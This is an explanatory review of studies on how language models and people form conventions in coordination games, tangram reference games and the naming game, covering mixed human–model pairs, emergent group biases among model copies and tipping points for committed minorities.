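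The few failures came from overly elaborate codes. In one game the target was 1B and the hinter simply showed 1B. GPT-5.4, as guesser, had worked out a code that could distinguish nearly all the cards, but 1B meant something else in it, so GPT-5.4 picked 1A. Such codes became the norm when models wrote programs for the game. The programs sorted both hands and matched cards by position, ignoring what the cards had in common, and they coordinated poorly with one another.

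### A written rule against arbitrary conventions

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, and give it to all their agents. The text contains general principles and doesn't mention any particular game. Under their hand-written version, a model must avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The model checks whether a different but equivalent signalling code would have worked just as well, and whether two interchangeable players could have swapped roles.

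In Cat and Dog, the rule solved the problem. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 scored 5 in every game with their copies. In a later test, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 5 in every pairing. Worked examples of good coordination from three other games helped the same models far less, and their average scores still ranged from −1 to 7 across pairings.

The rule lowered the rate of serious failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped programs less, with clear gains only in Cat and Dog and the game with the red arrow.

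Only Alice needs to follow the rule in Cat and Dog, since any sensible Bob will name the animal he can see. Gemini 3.1 Pro, unlike its predecessor, seems to have removed the wall without being told to, and as Alice it scored 5 with every partner. Removing the wall should also work with a human Bob who has never heard of the rule, although nobody has tested a person and a model together in Cat and Dog. The rule is more useful to strangers and mixed pairs than to copies. Programs by Gemini 3 Pro earned 10 points with one another without the rule and 5 with it.

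The loss is larger when players have time to build a convention. Hayler and colleagues tested this in a ten-round version of the game that used coloured levers instead of animals. Removing the wall every round earns a safe 50 points. But after a round or two, the players can see which signal went with which lever, and the signals are reliable from then on. The table shows the average total for two copies.

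| Model | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 50.0 |

With the rule, the models removed the wall in every round and never formed a convention. Without it, GPT-5.2's copies ended below the safe total in 16 per cent of games, but their average was still far higher than with the rule. Lewis's account of precedent implies that an arbitrary convention stops being a gamble once both players have seen it work, but the rule doesn't account for this. Hayler and colleagues note that off-belief learning would have the same fault, since it treats even a partner's established habits as random.

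They also had a language model search for a better version of the rule by repeatedly editing it and keeping the edits that helped independently written programs work together. The winning version is about a third as long as the hand-written rule and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast. It favours actions that are reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have. Hayler and colleagues consider excessive caution preferable to the damaging misunderstandings that arise without a rule. That is right for a single round of Cat and Dog, where misreading a light loses 10 points and there is no second chance, but over ten rounds the same caution reduced the score of Grok's copies by almost half.

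## Describing abstract figures: human pairs, model pairs and mixed pairs

In the ten-round lever game, copies could rely on an arbitrary signal once both had seen what it went with. Psychologists have studied the same process in people since the 1960s with repeated reference games, in which two players refer to the same few objects over and over. The objects are often tangrams, ambiguous figures made of triangles, squares and other simple shapes. These figures have no agreed names, so the players have to come up with their own.

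Both players see the same grid of figures, usually in different orders. One player, the director, privately learns which figure is the target and describes it. The other, the matcher, picks the figure that seems to fit. Both then learn whether the choice was right. The game continues until every figure has been the target several times.

People's descriptions get much shorter over the rounds. In a 1964 experiment, a director who began with "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass" ended with "martini". Hawkins, Frank and Goodman's *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019) examines how this happens in 83 pairs of people, who described twelve tangrams six times each in an online chat.

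Directors shortened a description more after their partner had picked the right figure than after a mistake, and the effect was specific to that figure. This suggests that practice alone doesn't explain the shortening. Matchers also needed to reply less. In the first block of twelve rounds, 75 per cent of them sent at least one message, often a question, compared with 4 per cent in the last block.

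Directors dropped whole phrases at a time and were most likely to keep nouns. They were also more likely to keep a word that they had initially used for only one figure. If someone calls one figure a rabbit and mentions the triangles in six others, only "rabbit" identifies a single figure.

Different pairs settled on different names for the same figure, and in earlier experiments a pair's names didn't carry over to a new matcher. The names are conventions in Lewis's sense, because other names would have worked as well, although each holds for only two people.

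### GPT-5 with people and with a copy

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs. They kept data from 109 undergraduates, who each played 50 rounds with one partner and swapped roles after every round. Each of ten human-like tangrams was the target once in every block of ten rounds. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or a program, and those assigned to GPT-5 had to wait first, as if the website were looking for another player.

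GPT-5, which can read images as well as text, got the same instructions as the people, plus directions on how to format its answers. A matcher guessing at random would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, first block | Words per description, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
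| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |

The copies rose to 86 per cent in the second block and 99 per cent by the fourth. They overtook the human pairs, but their descriptions stayed long.

Jones and colleagues also measured word overlap, the number of distinct words that two successive descriptions of a figure share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Overlap rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 in human pairs, while in mixed pairs it started at about the same level and reached only 0.30. Pairs of copies had the highest overlap throughout, and by the last block theirs was twice that of the human pairs.

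This measure puts people at a disadvantage, because shortening a description lowers the overlap. If a director says "bird with one leg" and then "bird", the two descriptions share one word out of four, an overlap of 0.25, even though the pair has found a good name. Copies that repeat 56 words almost verbatim score much higher. Human pairs also shortened their descriptions faster than mixed pairs did, so a fair comparison of their overlap figures has to take that into account.

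### An advantage built during play

In the first block, copies were only 2 points more accurate than mixed pairs, but by the last block their lead had grown to about 29 points. In the naming questions, by contrast, copies agreed far more often than people even before anyone had a reason to match. With the tangrams, sharing weights and a prompt was almost no help at the start, and a copy that read another copy's description picked the wrong figure 44 per cent of the time.

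Jones and colleagues conclude that the copies built real conventions from their shared history, rather than simply being alike from the outset. That history would help even a player with no insight into its partner. After the first block, both copies have a record of which description went with which figure, so if the director repeats the earlier wording, the matcher can look up the answer. They also point out that models like GPT-5 can in principle recall earlier text without error, and that writing 56 words takes them no effort, so they have no reason to shorten their descriptions. The 30-point jump after a single pass through the figures fits this explanation.

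*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) shows that high word overlap between copies isn't by itself evidence of a convention. The study compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies with 42 human pairs on a tangram task. It also made artificial pairs by combining two players' descriptions of the same figure from different games. The players in an artificial pair had each described the figure, but not to each other.

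For people, the odds that a message contained shared wording were about seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. For GPT-5, about 98 per cent of messages contained shared wording in both kinds of pair. The model's messages were also about eight times as long as people's, so some overlap was almost inevitable. Copies therefore use similar words whether or not they have a history together. This similarity can't explain why Jones and colleagues' copies improved from 56 to 99 per cent, because it was there from the beginning.

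### Why mixed pairs fell behind

Jones and colleagues looked for reasons in the descriptions by having a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, sort them by whether they compared the figure to something, as in "the ice skater", or listed its shapes.

| Pair | Analogy | Geometric | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 68% | 12% | 13% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 5% | 38% | 57% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 24% | 23% | 52% |

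An analogy is short and easy to remember, but it works only if the partner can see the likeness. A list of shapes and angles relies less on the partner's imagination, but a person has to check it against ten similar figures and will barely remember it a block later.

The other proposed cause is that GPT-5 didn't reliably reuse descriptions that had worked with people. People with either kind of partner, and GPT-5 with its copy, reused more of a description if it had led to the right choice the last time. When GPT-5 directed a person, an earlier success made no significant difference. Because the players took turns directing, the last successful description could have been the person's own, in which case keeping it would have meant adopting the person's words. In the examples that Jones and colleagues give, people often proposed a short name and GPT-5 went on describing shapes.

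GPT-4.1 behaved similarly in a puzzle task from *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). People adopted the model's expressions more often than it adopted theirs.

People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, which may have slowed the move to short names. Eighty-three per cent of those paired with GPT-5 thought their partner was an AI.

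### A prompt that made the model sound human

Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment with 142 participants to test whether style was the whole problem. They prompted GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They then compared this "humanlike" version with the original and with human partners.

The new prompt largely removed both suspected causes. Analogies made up 53 per cent of descriptions in the mixed pairs, and GPT-5 kept more of each description that had worked. Messages were no longer than those of human pairs. Fifty-nine per cent of participants believed this version was a person, compared with 12 per cent for the original.

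However, accuracy improved only slightly over the original prompt and remained far below that of human pairs. Word overlap was also lower than in human pairs, and its increase over the original prompt could have been due to chance.

Copies with the humanlike prompt did very well with each other, even though their descriptions were now as short as people's. A typical description started as "leaping dancer" followed by a list of body parts, and was eventually shortened to "leaping dancer". Jones and colleagues therefore suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting a figure before they can build on each other's descriptions, and that the ability to form conventions belongs to a pair rather than an individual.

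That is a plausible reading, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because nobody checked whether people and GPT-5 see the same dancer. A simpler contributing factor is how Jones and colleagues refined the prompt. They watched games between copies and adjusted it until the descriptions looked human and got shorter at a human rate. This process didn't favour names that people would understand over names that only another copy would.

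A study in which mixed pairs succeeded supports the idea that interpretation is the obstacle. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had 45 people learn made-up words such as "watopo" for items that differed in shape, colour and number. The people then played a reference game with another person or with Llama 3 70B, which was given the same words. Human, model and mixed pairs all learned to communicate reliably, and mixed pairs' final vocabularies were more like those of human pairs than those of model pairs. The players shared a vocabulary from the start, and Llama received each item as a list of properties, such as "blue" and "2", so it had no ambiguous picture to interpret.

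### When pairs of copies failed too

Zeng, Li and colleagues reached a different result for copies in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026). Their players described photographs of baskets, which also lack obvious individual names. The director saw twelve baskets in order, and the matcher had to pick them out from a set with a few extras and put them in the same order. Each pair did this four times, keeping the same roles, and could chat as much as they liked.

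The model was GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off for speed. The study included 32 human pairs, 18 pairs of copies and 39 mixed pairs. Human pairs improved from 80 per cent accuracy to over 90 per cent, while pairs of copies started at 92 per cent and fell to 77. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85 per cent and dropped by about 15 points a round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lowest and stayed flat, although these pairs exchanged the most words.

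Some of the decline was due to errors. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or added new details to a description that had already worked. As a matcher, it tended to repeat the whole description back. Some people gave up after asking a GPT-5.2 director for clarification without success.

Zeng and colleagues also tried other settings and pairings, running each only once or twice. The table shows accuracy by round, with the director named first in pairs of different models.

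| Pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 copies, no reasoning | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 copies, low reasoning | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 copies, high reasoning | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 92% | 71% | 75% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 83% | 83% | 75% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25% | 42% | 50% | 8% |
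| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 33% | 50% | 50% | 63% |

These few runs suggest that copies can maintain their accuracy when they reason. Zeng and colleagues read the rows with reasoning as showing no common ground, because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but a pair that starts at 92 or 100 per cent has almost no room to rise. By the last round, pairs of different models did worse than copies in every case, so copies had a coordination advantage here too, even though they didn't improve.

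The conflict with Jones and colleagues could come from differences in the objects, the roles, the amount of conversation, the model or its reasoning setting. Using tangrams isn't enough to ensure that copies succeed. According to *TRACE* (2026), an earlier experiment by Zhao and Conwell tested five models on tangrams, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Human pairs improved from 78 to 96 per cent over six rounds, but the model pairs formed no comparable conventions.

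Researchers from both teams then ran a follow-up, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 played five rounds with the baskets. Some pairs got the basket study's general advice to be concise but informative. Others got a version of the humanlike tangram prompt, with blunt orders such as "SERIOUSLY—in later rounds just 1-2 words".

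With the general advice, copies of GPT-5.2 used about 1,250 words a round and copies of GPT-5.5 about 710, and neither number fell much. The blunt orders cut these totals by 63 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 76 per cent for GPT-5.5. Under those orders, the GPT-5.5 copies used 33 words in the last round to describe all twelve baskets, fewer than three each, and were still 97.5 per cent accurate. Zeng, Paige and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies disagreed because their prompts differed.

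That explains the disagreement about length but not about accuracy, which stayed high under both prompts. Something else must have stopped the decline, and a likely cause is a difference in what the copies could remember. In the original basket study, each copy saw a round's pictures only during that round, as a person would. It could later read that a basket was tall with two small handles, but couldn't check which basket the description referred to. In the follow-up, the copies kept the pictures from every earlier round, marked to show which placements had been right.

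If copies succeed by looking up old descriptions, taking away the old pictures would remove what they need. This remains an inference, because the follow-up didn't compare copies with and without the old pictures, and it also changed other details of how the program presented the task. It had no human players, so it doesn't show whether the extra memory would have helped mixed pairs. In both original studies, a person did better with another person than with the model.

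### Training a model to form conventions with people

Ordinary training gives a model no reason to be brief or to build on a partner's understanding. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues trained a version of Gemma 3 12B to do both. The model described one of four images to a second model, which guessed which image was meant. For each target image, the first model produced four candidate descriptions, and the training favoured the shortest one that led to a correct guess.

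Suppose the candidate descriptions have 12, 8, 5 and 3 words, and only the 3-word one fails. The training then teaches the model to prefer the 5-word description to each of the others. Because each image comes up five times in a game, and the model sees the earlier rounds, it can learn that a shorter description is enough once the partner has seen a longer one.

The researchers then tested the trained model with human matchers, who knew they were playing with a "robot". Over a game, its messages about photographs became 41 per cent shorter while people's success rose by about 16 per cent. For tangrams, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. Vaduguru and colleagues report that by the fourth repetition people also chose faster than they did with models that don't adapt, by 52 per cent for photographs and 35 per cent for tangrams.

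Both parts of the reward, success and brevity, mattered. A model trained only for success was more accurate with people, but its messages were much longer and didn't shrink. A model trained only for brevity wrote short messages that another model, GPT-5 mini, could hardly use, and accuracy on the photographs was near chance.

This worked even though the model practised only with another model, whereas Jones and colleagues' copies developed descriptions that people couldn't follow. The difference probably comes from how the models learned to describe images. Vaduguru and colleagues started from captions that people had written, and for the tangrams they first trained the model's image processing on people's descriptions of such figures. The model therefore began with descriptions like those people write, and it learned through the practice games which words it could leave out.

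The task was also easier than the one in Jones and colleagues' game. The matcher chose among four images instead of ten, and the model always described while the person always guessed. In their game, GPT-5 also had to understand and adopt the person's names for the figures. Nobody has yet tested whether a model trained in this way can do that.

Human directors were less consistent than the usual account of shrinking descriptions suggests. In the photograph games, 9 of 30 human directors kept rewording their descriptions, as did 6 of 12 in the tangram games. Their partners took longer to respond, as did the partners of models that don't adapt.

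Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took their examples from human conversation instead of practice games. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mention more than once, such as "the Seattle Christmas parade", which later becomes "the parade". They trained two small models to prefer the fuller phrase at the first mention and the shorter one at a later mention. The models also learned to write a special marker before a repeated mention.

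The test was a reference game with words instead of pictures. The director had to describe one of four everyday items, such as a dustpan, without using its name. Over six repetitions, the trained Gemma 2 9B shortened its messages from 42 characters to 31 (26 per cent), and the trained Llama 3.1 8B from 48 to 42 (14 per cent). Accuracy rose as the messages got shorter. Without the training, the models didn't become more efficient and often wrote longer messages as the game went on. People in the same game shortened theirs to 17 characters, but this figure leaves out about a third of the human directors, who kept changing their descriptions.

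The matcher in these tests was GPT-4o mini, so the study has no results for people listening to the trained models. Hua and colleagues justify the substitution with 49 games between two people, in which directors who settled on stable descriptions did about as well as similar directors had done with a GPT matcher. Those games show that GPT-4o mini understands people's descriptions about as well as people do, but not that people would understand a trained model's descriptions as well as GPT-4o mini does. The tangram games between copies of GPT-5 are a reason to doubt that GPT-4o mini can stand in for people here.

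## The naming game: conventions that form in groups of copies

When two players settle on a name for a tangram, only that pair shares it, but a convention like driving on the right holds among people who have mostly never met. Researchers use the naming game to study how such wide agreement can arise. According to *Detection of communities with Naming Game-based methods*, Luc Steels devised the game to test whether a language can organise itself, and Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues published a simpler version in 2006.

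In the 2006 version, each simulated agent keeps an initially empty list of names for one object. At each step, one agent says a name from its list to another agent, inventing one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it. The group ends up with a single name, although no agent sees the whole group or tries to unite it.

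### Twenty-four copies and ten letters

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, replaced the simulated agents with copies of a language model. Their main experiment used groups of 24 copies, with ten letters as the possible names. A program drew two copies at random, and each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both copies gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The program then drew another pair.

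Each copy's prompt listed only its own last five meetings, with the letters both players chose and the points. The program shuffled the ten letters for every copy in every meeting, so copies couldn't match by picking the first one. The prompt described a two-player game and never mentioned a group, so a copy had a reason to match its next partner but not to consider what the other copies did.

The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. With every model, groups came to use a single letter. Early meetings rarely succeeded, and several letters were about equally popular until one quickly took over. Groups reached agreement within 15 population rounds for every model except Llama 2, the least advanced of the four. A population round is long enough for each copy to play once or twice on average. Groups of 200 copies also agreed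 on a letter, as did groups that could choose any of the 26 letters.

The takeover is easiest to follow with only two letters, Q and M. Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 chose at each step.

1. **First meeting.** A copy with no memory picks Q 49 per cent of the time and M 51 per cent, so two copies match about half the time.
2. **Second meeting.** A copy that matched repeats its letter 99 per cent of the time. A copy that didn't match takes its partner's letter 97 per cent of the time. After a mismatch, then, the two copies usually swap letters, and the number of copies using each letter stays the same.
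3. **Third meeting.** The swaps are no longer even. Suppose a copy that has matched on M meets one that has matched on Q. Afterwards the first keeps M 16 per cent of the time, but the second keeps Q only 6 per cent of the time. On average, 1.1 of these two copies will say M next, where only one did before.
4. **Later meetings.** M gains a little in encounters like these, so copies hear it from more and more partners. Their memories fill with M, and they stop trying Q.

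### A group bias that single copies lack

M became the convention even though individual copies had no significant preference for it at the start. In 10,000 first choices, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. The other three models also had no significant initial preference between Q and M, but groups of each model settled on one letter more often than the other. Ashery and colleagues call the favoured letter the strong convention and the other the weak one.

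The bias comes from how the model reacts to its history. After playing M and then Q and failing to match its partner both times, a copy chose M next 85 per cent of the time. After failing with Q and then M, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Testing a model once with an empty memory can't reveal this effect. When all 26 letters were available, though, groups always settled on A because single copies already overwhelmingly preferred it.

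Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, examined how the bias changes with group size. For eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive, they recorded how likely four models were to say each word after every one of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five meetings. They could then simulate thousands of copies by looking up these probabilities, and the results closely matched those from running the models directly in smaller groups.

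A single copy of GPT-4o had no preference between "White" and "African". The table shows how often groups of copies settled on "African".

| Copies in the group | Settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck soon fills most copies' memories, and the group adopts it. Chance differences average out in a large group, so the small bias in how copies react determines the result. The group size at which the result becomes certain ranged from two copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

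Groups could also reverse a single copy's preference. A single copy of Llama 3.1 leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Qwen and Phi groups chose "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups chose "his", although single copies of all four had nearly the same tendencies. Large Llama groups never agreed on two of the eleven pairs, "old/young" and "less/more".

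In these simulations any copy could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same recorded probabilities in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, but let each copy meet only certain neighbours. When every copy had four neighbours, the Llama groups did settle on one word of the "old/young" pair. GPT-4o groups that had chosen "she" over "he" when everyone could meet mostly chose "he" instead. The winning word therefore depends on who meets whom as well as on the model.

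### Committed minorities

Once a group has settled on a convention, it is stable if nobody interferes, with a few exceptions. To test how firmly conventions hold, Ashery and colleagues took groups that had long agreed on one letter and added a "committed minority" of copies that always said the other one. The critical mass, or tipping point, is the smallest share of committed copies that makes the whole group switch. Below that share, the group stays mixed because the committed copies never switch.

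The critical mass ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3, which is a single copy in a group of 48, to 67 per cent for Llama 2. Overturning a weak convention took a smaller minority than overturning a strong one. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned their weak convention without any committed copies.

Passaro and colleagues measured the critical mass in simulated groups of 10,000 copies. The table gives the median critical mass across word pairs for groups in which any copy could meet any other, excluding conventions that collapsed on their own.

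| Model | To overturn the weak word | To overturn the strong word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 17% |
| QwQ-32B | 23% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 26% | 29% |

The tipping point therefore depends on the model and on which name is replacing which. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Indirect tipping*, from groups of a DeepSeek model choosing among eight words for emotions. A minority of 3 per cent could move the group from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63 per cent. They also found that the critical mass changes with the size of the group until the group is large. The tipping point also depends on where the committed copies are in the network. In Passaro and colleagues' most uneven network, where a few copies had many more neighbours than the rest, the median tipping point was 3 per cent when the committed copies held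 the best-connected places and 16 per cent when they were placed at random.

### Comparison with people

The human figure comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). Ten groups of people first agreed on a name, and then the researchers added scripted players who insisted on a new one. These players made up 15 to 35 per cent of each group. According to the review *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), very few people switched when the scripted players made up less than 25 per cent of the group, while 72 per cent adopted the new name when they made up 25 per cent or more.

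In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the naming game with twelve small open models, again with 24 copies and ten names, and compared the results with the human experiments. People in such experiments always form a convention. Ten of the twelve models did so in most runs, and the other two never did under the standard settings.

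Six models reached a convention after 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. In the five whose records survived, copies matched without any apparent negotiation in each of the first 20 meetings, always on the first name in the list, which every copy had seen in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each copy its own shuffled list, these five models still agreed, but needed 75 to 129 meetings. They settled on the same name as before, so the copies shared a preference for the name itself as well as a habit of taking the first one. Copies showed the same similarity when they named cities, and here it helps the group reach a convention sooner.

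Even with shuffled lists, the language models that converged did so 2 to 28 times faster than the classical simulated model, which took a median of 2,076 meetings. This doesn't show how they compare with people, and the size of the gap may depend on how the classical model is set up. When Ashery and colleagues simulated it with the same constraints as their language models, its success rate rose much as theirs did.

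Bin Tareaf could measure a tipping point for seven models, and none was in the human range of 21 to 25 per cent. Five needed a minority of 30 per cent or more, and in two other models the convention survived every minority tested, up to 40 per cent. Conventions in these seven models were harder to overturn than conventions among people. The remaining two tipped at 20 per cent, which is not clearly different from the human result, since a single copy is 4 per cent of a group of 24 and the human range comes from one experiment. All twelve models tested are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so these results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

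### Have the models read the papers?

The naming game has a long published history, which is probably in language models' training data. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the copies may just be reproducing it. They asked 14 models, ten times each, whether the instructions from Ashery and colleagues' experiment reminded them of anything in social science. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. Many, though fewer, predicted that the whole game would converge on one choice.

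Barrie and Törnberg also object that the experiment's code, like the classical game, makes copies keep a name once they have matched on it, so further matches on that name are trivial.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, argue that keeping a successful name is a standard part of the game and doesn't by itself produce agreement across a group. If one pair settles on Q and another on M, and each keeps using its letter, the group stays divided. The step-by-step measurements also weaken the objection about the code, because Llama 3.1's own answers repeated a successful letter 99 per cent of the time.

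To test for data leakage, the researchers asked the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. A model with that belief would predict convergence between two players, and the advice it gave, to stay with the first success, would hinder a group. The reply also points out that if copies were following a memorised script, they would ignore a committed minority, and Llama 3.1 groups would not drift away from a convention that already works.

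Barrie and Törnberg's test shows that models recognise the type of game and know a sensible way to play it, but not that this knowledge causes their choices. In Bin Tareaf's study, whether a model recognised the experiment did not predict how it behaved. The reply shows that copies couldn't have got the details from the literature, since they couldn't have learned from any paper on the naming game that M will beat Q or that 2 per cent is enough to overturn a convention. It leaves open whether copies learned the general habit of repeating successes and imitating partners from accounts of such games. People can learn it that way too. Barrie and Törnberg mention research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

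For someone playing with the copies, the origin of the habit matters less than its effect, because either way the group settles on a name that is hard to predict from any single copy.

### Joining a group that has already settled

Nobody appears to have put a person into a settled group of copies in the naming game, but the rules suggest that a newcomer could join with at most one mismatch. The newcomer has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the group's letter at the first meeting, then sees the partner's letter and can use it from then on. There would be more mismatches if the convention were harder to copy than a letter, like the tangram descriptions that copies of GPT-5 understood and people did not.

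Changing the convention would be much harder. One person among 24 copies is 4 per cent of the group, below most of the tipping points above. A newcomer who insisted on another letter would usually keep losing points unless the group's convention was very weak. In a large group, the model's bias would also have practically guaranteed from the start the letter that the newcomer adopts.

The closest experiment mixed people and models from the beginning. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 24 from students at Chinese universities and copies of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can read images. For 40 rounds, randomly paired players each described the same tangram in one English sentence and earned more when their sentences were more similar. Players knew a partner might be an AI but not how many AIs were in the group. The table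 shows the average similarity of all sentences in the last round, with 1 meaning identical.

| Share of copies | People in the group | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a few copies help people agree, an intermediate share disrupts agreement, and a large majority restores it around the copies' convention. Each row is a single group, so some of the differences could be specific to those players. The share of copies isn't the only influence, since a weaker version of the model at the same one-third share gave a similarity of 0.73 instead of 0.53.

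The evidence about which side adapted more is more consistent. In all three groups where copies made up at least a third of the members, people's descriptions moved towards the copies' starting point more than the reverse. The copies' descriptions were more alike at the start and changed less from round to round. The final descriptions in the group with 12.5 per cent copies used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while those in the group with 75 per cent used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical".

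People went along with this but didn't like it. Those in the group with 75 per cent copies agreed less with the final description than those in the group with 12.5 per cent. In groups with up to half copies, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. In the group with 75 per cent, they were more willing, though that group had only six people.

These people took part from the first round, before the group had settled on a convention. Mohan and Biro (2026) tested late arrivals in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, but only in human pairs who had to match colours. When an experienced player was paired with a beginner, they formed a convention faster than before, but not the one the experienced player had used previously. A newcomer to a pair is half of it and can help shape the new convention, whereas a person joining 24 copies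 faces partners who nearly all remember the same name.

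## How quickly people learn a machine partner's habits

A newcomer to a group of copies that has settled on a letter needs only one meeting to learn it. A person who plays repeatedly with one model that keeps giving the same answer likewise needs only one round to learn that answer.

Suppose the model gives answer *r* with probability *p*(*r*), and let *P* be the largest of these probabilities, the one for its favourite answer. Two copies match with a probability equal to the sum of *p*(*r*)² over all answers. A person who knows the favourite and always gives it matches with probability *P*. No answer is more likely than the favourite, so *p*(*r*)² is never more than *P* × *p*(*r*). Since the probabilities add up to 1,

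sum of *p*(*r*)² ≤ *P* × sum of *p*(*r*) = *P*.

An informed person therefore matches the model at least as often as a copy does, because the person always gives the model's most common answer, while a copy sometimes gives a rarer one. The two rates are equal only if the model gives all its possible answers equally often or always gives the same one.

The number question shows how large the difference can be. When the models in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues tried to match, 78.8 per cent of their answers were the number 1, and the next four most common answers made up 13.7, 5.3, 1.1 and 0.5 per cent. These shares pool 16 models, but the table assumes a single model that answers in the same proportions and shows how often a person would match it.

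| What the person knows | Chance of matching |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and answers as people in the experiment did | 17% |
| One earlier answer, and repeats it | 64% |
| Three earlier answers, and gives the most common | 72% |
| The model's favourite answer | 79% |

After one round, a person can do exactly as well as a copy by repeating the model's answer, because that answer is a random draw from the same probabilities that the copy draws from. Learning the model's most common answer adds another 15 points.

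The copies' agreement rate also sets bounds on how often an informed person could match a model across all twelve questions. *P* is at least the agreement rate, as shown above, and at most its square root, because the agreement rate is a sum of squares that includes *P*². Copies matched 72 per cent of the time on average, so a person who knew each model's favourite answers would match it between 72 and 85 per cent of the time. The estimate for people who know nothing about the model was 30 per cent.

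Knowing a model's usual answers also helps a person when the players have to give different answers. The person can choose an answer the model never gives, whereas copies of the model gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time when the goal was to differ.

### When one fact is enough

The calculation assumes that the same question comes back, that the person sees the model's answer, and that the model doesn't change its choice.

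When the question changes, the person has to start again. Knowing that a model names Toyota when asked for a car brand doesn't help the person guess which city it will name. If the question asks for a number and the person learns only that the two answers differed, that round rules out just the number the person chose.

A model's choice can also change with the wording of the prompt. The models' favourite number was 7 when they picked freely and 1 when they tried to match. A developer can replace the model altogether, and a model that sees the person's answers may adapt to them. In the naming game, copies of Llama 3.1 nearly always switched to their partner's letter after a mismatch, so a person who also switched would usually fail again. With a partner like that, a person doesn't need to learn its preferred letter and can usually match it by repeating their own.

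Learning a partner's habit doesn't always make it a good one to follow. In battle of the sexes, a person who noticed that GPT-4 insists on its own favourite could match it every time, but would earn 7 points a round instead of the 8.5 that taking turns gives.

### Learning a partner's timing

Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, used a two-player version of the card game The Mind, where the only clue to a partner's habits is how long the partner waits. At level 1 each player gets one card from a deck numbered 1 to 100, at level 2 each gets two cards from a fresh deck, and so on up to level 10. Together the players have to put down all their cards in ascending order, without seeing each other's cards, communicating or taking turns. If you hold a 9, you should play it quickly, and if you hold an 80, you should wait to see whether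 your partner has something lower. Playing a card while the partner still holds a lower one is an error.

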